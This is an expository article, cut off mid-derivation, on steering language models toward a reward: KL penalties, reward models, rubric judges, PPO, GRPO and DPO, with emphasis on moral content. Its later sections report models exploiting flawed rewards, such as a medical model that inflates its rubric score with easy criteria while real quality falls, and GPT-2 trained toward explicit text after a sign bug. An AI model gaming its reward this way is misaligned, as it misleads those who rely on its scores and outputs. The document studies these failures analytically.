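# Steering Language Model Text Toward a Reward, and Its Limits for Moral and Value-Laden Content

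## What steering text toward a reward means

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Steering the model toward a reward means changing those probabilities, or changing how a program draws text from them, so that the output scores higher on some numerical measure. The measure can be almost anything that yields a number, such as the length of an answer, a classifier's estimate that a review is favourable, or a grade from a panel of readers. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a network fitted to people's choices between answers. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, and most developers of chat assistants have used it since.

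Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which was trained only on raw text, names George W. Bush and then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had RLHF and other further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Both models had the fact, but they differ in what they are likely to write around it. The difference cannot be attributed to RLHF alone, since it was only one of several stages in the further training, but the comparison gives a fair idea of the kind of change involved.

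### Texts as probabilities, rewards as numbers

The pieces of text are called tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. A model gives each token a probability that depends on everything before it. As Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, set out, the probability of a whole text is the product of these token probabilities. Write x for the prompt, y for the text that follows it and y₁, y₂, y₃ for the tokens of y:

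π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

Given a prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over texts. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the first token has probability 0.5, the second 0.4 given the first, and the third 0.9 given both, the three-token text has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. The distribution, written π, is called a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, where a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Lambert explains that for language models, the prompt is the situation, the entire completion is a single action, and the completion as a whole receives one reward.

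The *base model*, written π₀ here, is the model before steering. Papers often call it the reference model. It has usually already had some training in following instructions.

A *reward* is any function r(x, y) that takes a prompt x and a text y and returns one number. Engineers may write this function by hand or train a separate network, called a reward model, to compute it. The definition does not require the number to correspond to anything valuable.

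### Why the objective carries a penalty

The most obvious objective is the expected reward, the average of r(x, y) over texts from the policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that if one text has the highest reward for a prompt, the policy that maximises this objective gives that text probability one and every other text probability zero. This would happen even if the reward measured quality perfectly, though flaws in the reward make the result worse. The paper considers this a problem even for translation and summarisation, where a single best output might seem sufficient, because a full distribution also carries information about the model's uncertainty and the single most likely output is often poor.

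Steering text toward a reward can produce gibberish, as an early experiment shows. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue excerpts from novels in a way that a sentiment classifier would score as positive. With no restraint on the training, two separate continuations of one romantic passage both opened with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier had been trained on Amazon reviews, and its scores meant little on text so different from them.

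The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the base model. The charge is proportional to the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which for a given prompt is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ],

with the sum running over all texts y. It is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The average runs over the steered policy's own texts, so the expensive move is to make likely what the base model made unlikely, and any probability at all on a text that the base model gives zero makes the divergence infinite.

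If a policy discards every text outside some set and leaves the relative probabilities inside it unchanged, its KL divergence from the base model is minus the natural logarithm of the set's probability under the base model. Ziegler and colleagues held their sentiment policy at 10 nats, which is equivalent to keeping a set with about 1/22,000 of the base model's probability. For a policy rewarded for vivid description, they chose 6 nats, or about 1/400. Both are large changes for continuations of only 24 tokens.

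The penalised objective is then

J(π) = (expected reward) − β · KL(π‖π₀).

The penalty weight β sets how heavily movement away from the reference distribution is penalized (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). A small β penalizes movement only lightly, so the reward steers the text more strongly. (Some papers put 1/β in front of the divergence, so a large β in those papers corresponds to a small β here.) The penalty is easy to compute because the probability of a text is a product of token probabilities, and its logarithm is therefore a sum. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which the penalty is applied at each token and the reward is added once, at the end.

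Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to preserve variety and to keep the policy in the region where the reward was valid. It was also part of the task, because they asked people to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the penalty for coherence and relevance. The base model therefore supplies whatever the reward leaves out.

### The reward-tilted distribution

The penalised objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Fix a prompt and drop x from the notation. Texts of bounded length over a finite vocabulary form a finite set, so the sums cause no trouble. Putting both terms of the objective under one sum gives

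J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log[ π(y) / ( π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ].

The expression π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because its values need not sum to one. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

p(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting p into the objective yields

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖p).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals p. So p is the one best policy, and its score is β · log Z. The policy p is called the *reward-tilted distribution*, and it consists of the base model's probabilities, each multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled to sum to one.

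Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. This reading is useful in practice because it separates choosing a target from reaching it. A poor result can come from a reward that describes the wrong target or from training that doesn't reach the right one. The second problem is fairly common. For example, Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the exact optimum for their sentiment reward, and their policy still fell well short of it after two million training continuations, though longer training closed most of the gap.

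Under this formula, only differences between the rewards for a prompt matter, because Z absorbs any constant added to all of them. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. One can therefore interpret a reward of 7 only by knowing β and the other rewards for that prompt.

### A worked example

Suppose the prompt is "I forgot to water my neighbour's plants" and the base model can produce only three replies. A crude reward counts the pieces of moral advice in each reply.

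| Reply | Reward | Base probability | After steering, β = 1 | After steering, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "These things happen." | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| "You should tell her." | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| "You should tell her and replace any that died." | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

For β = 1, the multipliers are 1, e ≈ 2.72 and e² ≈ 7.39. Multiplying the base probabilities by them gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing these by their sum, 2.15, gives the fourth column. The expected reward rises from 0.5 to about 1.06, at a KL divergence of about 0.30 nats. Halving β squares the multipliers, which raises the expected reward to about 1.59 and the divergence to about 1.06 nats. This second step increases the reward slightly less than the first but adds about two and a half times as much divergence.

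Always giving the third reply would earn the full reward of 2, but its divergence is log 10, or 2.30 nats. At β = 1 that policy scores −0.30, compared with 0.5 for the base model and 0.77 for the tilted distribution. As β shrinks toward zero, so does the penalty for divergence. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) notes that in the limit all the probability goes to the texts with the highest reward.

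If we add a fourth reply, a long sermon with a base probability of one in a million and a reward of 10, it receives about 1 per cent of the steered probability at β = 1 and about 98 per cent at β = 0.5. Because the multiplier is exponential, a modest change in β can give nearly all the probability to a text that would almost certainly not appear in a thousand samples from the base model. A reward can look accurate on typical outputs and be badly wrong on the rare ones that strong steering makes likely, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) builds its analysis on this behaviour.

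### Steering reweights what the base model can already produce

If the base model gives the sermon a probability of exactly zero, no reward, however large, can raise that probability, since zero times any finite number is zero. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) concludes more generally that RLHF amplifies abilities already present in the base model and creates no new ones.

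Taken literally, the restriction rarely rules out any text, because the standard last step of a language model gives every token some positive probability. True zeros appear mainly when a program truncates the distribution during generation, for instance by sampling only from the k most probable tokens. In practice, the size of the probability matters, because reinforcement learning trains on texts sampled from the policy and cannot reinforce a text that is never sampled. For questions with correct answers, *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) gives polynomial bounds on the number of reward queries and training steps when the base model's probability of a correct response is not too small.

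Mathematics and physics problems allow a direct test of whether training toward a reward lets a model solve new problems, because a program can check the answers. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared twenty released models, all trained with a reward for correct final answers, with the models they started from. Some trained models solved problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight tries. After subtracting the reverse cases, these problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to any model's score on any of four problem sets. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model solved, and 3.5 per cent of those successes held up on resampling or reading. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit and from being right more often on problems the starting model could already solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*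 (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller test. Training turned 29 wrong answers on school mathematics problems into right ones, but the base model solved all 29 problems within 64 attempts.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), however, found in controlled experiments that reinforcement learning produced solutions the base model missed in 128 samples, provided that the model's original training had covered the task only lightly and the practice problems were at the limit of its ability. This is consistent with the formula, because a text missing from 128 samples can still have a positive probability. The formula also treats each prompt separately and describes only the optimum, not how training reaches it. In practice one network serves all prompts, so success on one problem can change the probabilities on another. "Reweighting"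 accurately describes the penalised optimum and is a good first approximation of what training does. It is less certain how well this applies to style or moral outlook than to checkable answers, since these experiments measured neither style nor moral outlook.

### Where the idea came from

Korbak and colleagues trace the penalised objective to work in 2017 and 2019 by Natasha Jaques and co-authors, who called it "conservative fine-tuning" and "KL-control". Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to large pretrained language models, using a reward based on human judgment. They paid people to pick the best of four continuations and fitted a reward model to the choices. With a reward model trained on 5,000 such comparisons, labellers preferred the steered model to the original 88 per cent of the time for positive sentiment and 86 per cent for vivid description.

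"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" reports a well-known accident in which a programming error flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty for drifting from the original model. The instructions had told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so overnight the model learned to write only that, and it wrote it fluently. The same method steers text toward low ratings as well as it does toward high ones.

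Also in 2019, *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues) steered GPT-2 without retraining it. They attached a small classifier that estimated the probability of an attribute a, such as negative sentiment, given a text y, and used it to nudge the model's internal activations at each token. Steered toward negative sentiment, the model continued "The potato" with "is a pretty bad idea". Their target was the base probability of a text multiplied by the classifier's probability of the attribute. This is the reward-tilted distribution again, with log p(a|y) as the reward and β = 1. They too found that the classifier alone soon made the text nonsensical, so they added a KL term to keep it near the base model.

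### Four questions about the number

All of this takes the reward as given, which does little harm when the reward measures sentiment or length. With *normative content*, meaning text that describes, judges or recommends conduct by moral or social standards, most of the difficulty lies in the reward itself. There are four questions to answer, and answering one does not settle the others. Can a single number represent someone's preferences among texts? If so, can a program learn that number from the judgments people actually supply? Does the learned number still track what they valued after an optimiser has pushed it as high as possible? When people disagree, whose judgment does it reflect?

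## Turning a judgment about text into a number

Counting the words in a text or checking a sum requires no judgment. When the question is whether a text is kind or gives good advice, the reward usually comes from a classifier that estimates how likely the text is to have some attribute, a reward model that predicts which of two texts people would choose, or a language model that grades the text against written criteria. All three methods lose part of the judgment they start from.

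### Attribute classifiers

To build an attribute classifier, someone labels texts as having or lacking the attribute. Training then fits a network to these labels, so that its output, a number between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that a labeller would apply the label. Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier of this kind, trained on Amazon reviews, for sentiment. Early work on moral reasoning also relied largely on such labels, including judgments of whether conduct was acceptable. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that these labels are too sparse and subjective to work well as rewards.

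The probability measures the classifier's confidence that the attribute is present, not how strongly it is present. "I quite liked it" is clearly favourable, so an accurate classifier may give it 0.99, the same score as a rave. The label also doesn't record why the labeller chose it.

The designer still has to convert the probability into a reward, and the choice of conversion can matter a great deal even when it leaves the ranking of texts unchanged. If the base model assigns two texts equal probability, the classifier outputs 0.90 for the first and 0.99 for the second, and β = 1, then using the probability itself as the reward makes the second text 1.09 times as likely as the first. Using the logarithm of the probability makes it 1.10 times as likely, and using the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], makes it 11 times as likely.

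### Reward models fitted to comparisons

People struggle to give a paragraph a meaningful numerical score but can often say which of two paragraphs is better, as Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, observes. Most reward models therefore learn from comparisons. The usual link between choices and numbers is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every text has a hidden reward and that the chance of preferring one text to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

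P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

Solving for the difference gives d = log[P/(1 − P)]. If people prefer one text to another 73 per cent of the time, its reward is higher by log(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0. An even split gives a gap of 0, a 90 per cent preference gives 2.2 and a 99 per cent preference gives 4.6.

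To find rewards that fit the data, developers train a network to make the following loss small, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = log(1 + exp(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen))).

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen text scores 1.0 above the rejected one, 0.69 if they score the same, and 1.31 if the chosen text scores 1.0 below. Suppose 100 people compare the same two texts and 73 choose the first. The average loss is then lowest when the predicted probability of choosing the first text is 0.73, which means it scores about 1.0 above the second. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. When a dataset has only one judgment per pair, the network has to estimate the odds from similar pairs.

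The gap measures how consistently people choose, not directly how much they care. A reply that 99 readers in 100 find very slightly better leads by 4.6, while one that 73 in 100 find far better leads by only 1.0. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions whether any true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering if comparisons are the only evidence for it. The belief that all preferences can be measured is much older than language models. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace it through Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasures and Frank Ramsey's work on probability, and note that a minority of economists reject it.

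### The arbitrary zero

If we add 5 to the reward of every reply to one prompt, the differences between those rewards stay the same, and so do the predicted choices and the loss. The zero point of each prompt's scores is therefore arbitrary when the reward model is trained only on comparisons between replies to the same prompt.

In Rawat's example, an owner decides whether to keep or replace an engine, and the engine's mileage serves as the prompt. At low mileage the true rewards are 1.0 for keeping and −0.5 for replacing, and at high mileage they are 0.2 and −0.5. Rawat computes the reward-tilted distribution and then works backwards to a set of rewards that would produce it. The recovered rewards are 0.24 and −1.26 at low mileage, and 0.30 and −0.40 at high mileage. They preserve the gap between keeping and replacing, which is 1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high mileage. But they make keeping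 the engine look slightly better at high mileage than at low mileage, although its true reward at high mileage is only a fifth as large.

This does not affect the steering described in the previous section, which also depends only on reward differences between replies to the same prompt. But it matters when someone averages rewards over different prompts or accepts every reply that scores above 3.

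### What comparisons leave out

The basic Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for a tie or a refusal to choose. If every reader is indifferent between two replies but has to pick one, the votes should split about evenly. They also split evenly if half the readers strongly favour one reply and half strongly favour the other, so the model gives the two replies about the same score in both cases.

One part of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests how reward models handle equally good answers. For example, the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers. A good reward model should score all seven above every wrong answer, and the differences among the seven scores should be smaller than the gap between them and the wrong answers' scores. The model that did best on the whole benchmark scored 81 out of 100 on this part.

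The data also don't record why a reader chose a reply or what kind of person the reader was. One reader may choose a reply because it is kind and another because it is short, and the two choices are recorded identically. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports that about half of the raters in one OpenAI project were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, about half were aged 25 to 34, and OpenAI had selected raters partly for agreement with its researchers. The fitted reward carries no record of any of this, or of how the raters disagreed. Raters also make mistakes. In an experiment the paper cites, people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

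### Rubrics and language-model judges

A *rubric* is a weighted list of criteria that keeps some of the reasons behind a judgment. A language model acting as judge decides whether a text meets each criterion. Experts or a model may write the list. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) instructs a model to sort criteria into essential, important and optional ones, plus "pitfalls" for common mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues, who trained models on moral dilemmas, used this formula:

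reward = (satisfied positive weight / total positive weight) − (triggered negative weight / total negative weight).

An invented rubric for the earlier prompt, "I forgot to water my neighbour's plants", gives each reply a score from −1 to 1. Reply A is "You should tell her and replace any that died. A decent neighbour would have remembered." Reply B is "These things happen. Replace any that died before she gets back and she need never know."

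| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises telling the neighbour | +5 | yes | no |
| Suggests replacing dead plants | +3 | yes | yes |
| Shows sympathy | +2 | no | yes |
| Scolds the user | −2 | yes | no |
| Suggests hiding what happened | −6 | no | yes |
| Reward | | 8/10 − 2/8 = 0.55 | 5/10 − 6/8 = −0.25 |

The two halves of the formula have separate totals, so deleting a criterion can change the score of a reply that never triggered it. If we delete the criterion about hiding what happened, scolding becomes the only negative criterion and subtracts a full point, which lowers Reply A's score from 0.55 to −0.20. Another common formula subtracts the negative weights from the positive ones and divides the result by the total positive weight. Under that formula, Reply A scores 0.60 with or without the deleted criterion.

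Weights may also not have the effect their author intended. Some judges give each criterion a graded score instead of a yes or no. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 when one criterion is met and 0.1 when it is not, but 0.6 and 0.4 for another. Meeting the first then adds four times as much reward as meeting the second, even with equal weights. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that such differences can arise even when the judge correctly distinguishes met criteria from unmet ones.

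### How criteria interact

Reply B earns 3 points for replacing the plants, although the replacement is part of the concealment. A weighted sum treats every criterion as separately valuable. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two relations between criteria that such a sum ignores. One criterion may be a prerequisite for another, as when credit for using evidence should depend on the facts being right. A criterion may also apply only in some circumstances. For instance, a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer makes sense only if the reply gives medical advice.

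To fix this, Lv and colleagues discount a criterion when the one it depends on fails. They set the dependent criterion to keep 20 per cent of its credit when the prerequisite is strong. If telling the neighbour were a strong prerequisite for replacing the plants, reply B would get 0.6 points for the replacement instead of 3. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, its average score on three benchmarks was 72.6 with this discount, 66.4 with a plain weighted sum, and 64.0 when a failed prerequisite removed the credit entirely. They consider such hard rules brittle because judges make mistakes.

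A high score on one criterion can also offset a low score on another. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model trained on a weighted sum of medical rubric criteria raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria withheld from training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Reminding a patient to drink water can add as much to the rubric score as a correct decision about urgent care, and is much easier to produce. The researchers then put the same criteria, word for word, into groups that counted only if every criterion was met, which recovered about a third of the loss. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) similarly sets the reward to zero if a reply fails any essential criterion. These all-or-nothing rules are in tension with the result of Lv and colleagues, and the best way to combine criteria probably depends on the task and on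 how reliable the judge is.

### How closely the scores match people's judgments

In RewardBench 2, a reward model has to pick the one right or clearly better answer out of four, so guessing gives 25 per cent. In mid-2025 the best model averaged 84.1, with 96.7 on safety but only 66.3 on precise instructions such as answering without the letter u. Most of the benchmark's questions have a checkable answer, so the results are less informative about matters of taste or the moral values that reward models favour.

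Language models that judge concrete criteria agree with people about nine times in ten. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the judge matched the human verdict on 89.3 per cent of 664 rubric items, though the annotators were two of the paper's authors. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) reports exact agreement of 91.8 per cent with psychologists over 1,080 items. In the most common disagreement, the judge gave full credit to a criterion that people considered only partly met. The 97.5 per cent agreement in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) comes from an easy test, since people gave the better text in each pair an average score of 0.97 out of 1 and the worse text 0.12.

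Agreement tends to be lower when a criterion calls for interpretation. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five models and three people rated the same items under different rubrics. For the quality of answers to cultural questions, agreement between models and people was 88 per cent as high as agreement among the people. On two rubrics that were more subjective, it was 58 and 66 per cent as high. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), however, found about as much agreement between its judge and people as among the people. It treats human agreement as the practical ceiling for a judge.

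That ceiling can be low. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed how physicians disagreed over medical conversations and left about 82 per cent of the variation unexplained. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) used the same benchmark to compare the majority verdict of five recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, with the physicians' majority. The match was 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect and tossing a coin gives at most about 0.5. The models ran at low reasoning settings, so this may understate what they can do.

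Han and Kim also had a model rewrite the rubric clauses on which the judges disagreed most. For news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on a standard index, but agreement with human experts did not detectably change. A clearer rubric can lead judges to agree on a reading that differs from the one people intended. The wording of a criterion can also cause scoring errors. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response failed a negatively worded criterion, then marked the criterion as met.

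Zhang and colleagues found GPT-5 too expensive to grade every training sample, so they trained a small model to imitate its verdicts, which added another source of error. The small model matched GPT-5's verdicts 87 per cent of the time on practical dilemmas and 69 per cent on reasoning within named ethical theories, though neither figure measures agreement with people.

### Whether accuracy predicts usefulness

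A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark is a fairly good predictor of how well it chooses among finished texts. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87.

Accuracy is a much weaker predictor of how well a reward model works in training. When Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a language model, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark gave similarly good results. Some high-scoring reward models gave poor results, especially those built from a different fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 than the model being trained. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but "not sufficient". In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language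 models with 13 reward models, using a separate reward model as a stand-in for the truth. The correlation between accuracy and improvement was sometimes negative. It stayed below 0.4 even with a refined measure of accuracy that ignored errors likely to be harmless.

One reason is that accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, while the reward-tilted distribution depends on the gaps between them. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 put three replies in the same order as rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, but at β = 1 the second set barely changes the base model. Picking the best of 16 answers uses only the order, which may be why accuracy predicts the results of that method better. Benchmarks also tend to use texts from other models, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on those texts can mislead, because training applies the reward to the policy's own outputs.

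The effect of a scoring error also depends on which texts it affects. Training generally makes a text more likely only if its reward is above the policy's current average, so swapping the scores of two texts that are both well below average usually does no harm. Some errors even help. In one simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best text had a reward of 1, a mediocre but more common text had 0.8 and all others had −1. Training put most of the probability on the mediocre text and stalled there. When they wrongly scored that text −1, training moved directly to the best one. Rubrics can cause the same problem by giving partial credit. When Shang and colleagues gave half a point for each of two instructions, a model sometimes learned only the easier one. It learned both when they rewarded only complete success.

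## Training a model to score higher

The reward-tilted distribution is the best policy for a given reward and penalty weight, but computing it directly is infeasible for a real language model because the constant Z is a sum over every possible text. Developers approximate it by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside the network. If they have a reward that can score any text, they can sample texts from the model, score them and reinforce the better ones. If they have only comparisons between texts, they can fit a reward model to the comparisons and then do the same, or train the language model on the comparisons directly.

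### Reinforcing texts that score above a baseline

The gradient of the expected reward is the direction in weight space along which the expected reward rises fastest. For a fixed prompt, with ∇ standing for the derivative with respect to the weights,

∇ Σ π(y) · r(y) = Σ r(y) · ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) · r(y) · ∇log π(y).

The last step uses the identity ∇π = π · ∇log π to turn the gradient into an average over the policy's own texts, which a program can estimate from samples. Methods built on this estimate are called *policy-gradient* methods. The formula contains the reward but not its derivative, so the reward can come from a word counter, a neural network or a human grader.

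In practice, programs subtract a *baseline* b from the reward and use r(y) − b, called the *advantage*. Because probabilities sum to one, the average of ∇log π(y) over the policy's texts is zero, so subtracting b doesn't change the average gradient. But it makes estimates from a few samples much less noisy. If every reward lies between 7 and 9, training without a baseline pushes up the probability of every text it samples. With a baseline of 8, it pushes up the probability of texts that score above 8 and pushes down the probability of those that score below.

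In the earlier example about the neighbour's plants, the three replies have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and base probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The expected reward is 0.5, and using it as the baseline gives advantages of −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose the model has one adjustable score for each reply and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. The average first update to each score is then proportional to the reply's probability times its advantage, which gives −0.30, 0.15 and 0.15. "You should tell her and replace any that died" has three times the advantage of "You should tell her", but the model writes it a third as often, so both scores rise by the same amount. Training is therefore slow at first to raise the scores of good replies that the model rarely writes.

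When a text receives a single reward, every token in it gets the same advantage, so the word "any" gets as much credit as the word "tell". Over many samples, tokens that raise the reward appear more often in high-scoring texts, while the credit given to tokens that don't affect it roughly cancels out.

### Limiting the size of an update

Sampling from a large model is expensive, so it is tempting to make several updates from one batch of texts. But the gradient formula holds only for the policy that wrote them, and after a few updates the policy is a different one. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that repeated updates on the same data often change the policy destructively. Their remedy, *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), compares each action's probability under the current policy with its probability under the policy that produced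 the sample. For a language model the action is usually a token. If ρ is the ratio of the two probabilities and A is the advantage, PPO maximises the average of

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearer end of it. With ε = 0.2 and an advantage of 1.61, raising the token's probability by up to 20 per cent increases this term, and raising it further adds nothing. With a negative advantage, there is nothing to gain from lowering the probability by more than 20 per cent. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped value, so the gradient still pulls it back.

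Schulman and colleagues tested the idea on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that an untrained policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. Without clipping or a penalty, the average score was −0.39, mainly because of a very low score on one task. Clipping at ε = 0.2 gave an average of 0.82, while penalising KL divergence from the previous policy gave at most 0.74.

Clipping limits how far the model moves from the policy that wrote the current batch, while the penalty described in the first section limits how far it moves from the base model. Clipping still allows a token's probability to grow by 20 per cent in each of ten successive batches, which makes the token about six times as likely. Ziegler and colleagues therefore used both, making four passes over each batch with PPO and subtracting β · log[π(y)/π₀(y)] from each text's reward. Runs with the same β sometimes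 ended at quite different distances from the base model, so in some experiments they also adjusted β during training, by at most 2 per cent at a time, to hold the divergence near a target.

### Using other answers as the baseline

PPO usually estimates its baseline with a second network, which predicts from the text so far how much reward is still to come. This network is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when the reward arrives only at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, introduced *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which replaces the network with an average. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

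Suppose four answers receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.45 and their standard deviation is about 0.218.

| Reward | Minus the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.25 | −1.15 |
| 0.4 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| 0.4 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 1.61 |

Training raises the probability of every token in the last answer and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other three, with PPO's clipping still applied. The two answers that scored 0.4 become less likely, even though they are better than the worst one, because their scores are below the group's average. If all four answers had received the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing about the reward from this prompt.

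Dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall scale of the gaps between rewards. Rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.53 produce the same advantages as the rewards in the table, although the gaps between them are only a twentieth as large. The reward-tilted distribution depends on the size of those gaps, but under GRPO, small gaps on one prompt can affect the model as strongly as large gaps on another. If we treat the standard deviation as fixed, dividing the rewards by it has the same effect as multiplying β by it, so a prompt whose answers are nearly equal in quality gets a much weaker effective penalty. This seems harmless for right-or-wrong answers, but it is more worrying for a reward model or a rubric, where a difference of 0.01 may be noise.

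For GRPO, *DeepSeekMath* also moves the penalty out of the reward and into the training objective as a separate term, estimated for each token. If q is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy, the estimate is q − log q − 1. This is never negative. It is 0.19 for a token whose probability has doubled and 0.31 for one whose probability has halved, where a plain log-ratio would give 0.69 and −0.69. The two versions have the same average over the policy's samples.

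*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and used a KL penalty weight (β) of 0.04. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) used the same β with 8 answers per prompt. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which trained models on medical rubrics, also used 8 answers but had no effective KL penalty. Without the penalty, a model stays close to its starting point only because each update is small and training stops.

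### The same algorithm with the sign reversed

The policy-gradient formula uses the reward only as a multiplier, so it works equally well whatever the reward measures. If we reverse the signs of the four rewards above, the advantages become 1.15, 0.23, 0.23 and −1.61, and the same code trains the model toward the worst answer.

The 2019 accident described in the first section, in which GPT-2 learned to write only sexually explicit text, is a real case of this. Ziegler and colleagues explain that reversing only the reward would usually have produced incoherent text. But the bug also reversed the KL penalty, so the run in effect maximised −r with a working penalty. The optimum for that objective is the base model's probabilities multiplied by exp(−r/β) and rescaled. In the example of the neighbour's plants, with β = 1, this would raise "These things happen" from 0.60 to 0.83 and cut the most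 helpful reply from 0.10 to 0.02. All three replies are still fluent English, because the penalty preserves fluency, but it does not correct a reward that favours the wrong replies.

The model wrote explicit text even when the opening was innocuous. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), the blog post that accompanied the paper, adds that the researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it finished. The post suggests a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, so that a labeller who sees training going wrong can halt it. The labellers' judgments were sound throughout, and the reward model had learned those judgments well enough for the optimiser to find the text the labellers disliked most.

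### Training on comparisons directly

Reinforcement learning from comparisons first fits a reward model, then trains the policy against it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to merge these two stages. Its method, DPO, is the best-known form of preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts without a separate reward model.

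The derivation starts from the reward-tilted distribution,

p(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log[ p(y) / π₀(y) ] + β · log Z.

This expresses the reward through the policy that is optimal for it. It looks useless at first, since Z is the quantity that nobody can compute. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β · log Z is the same for both texts. Write w for the preferred text and l for the rejected one. Subtracting gives

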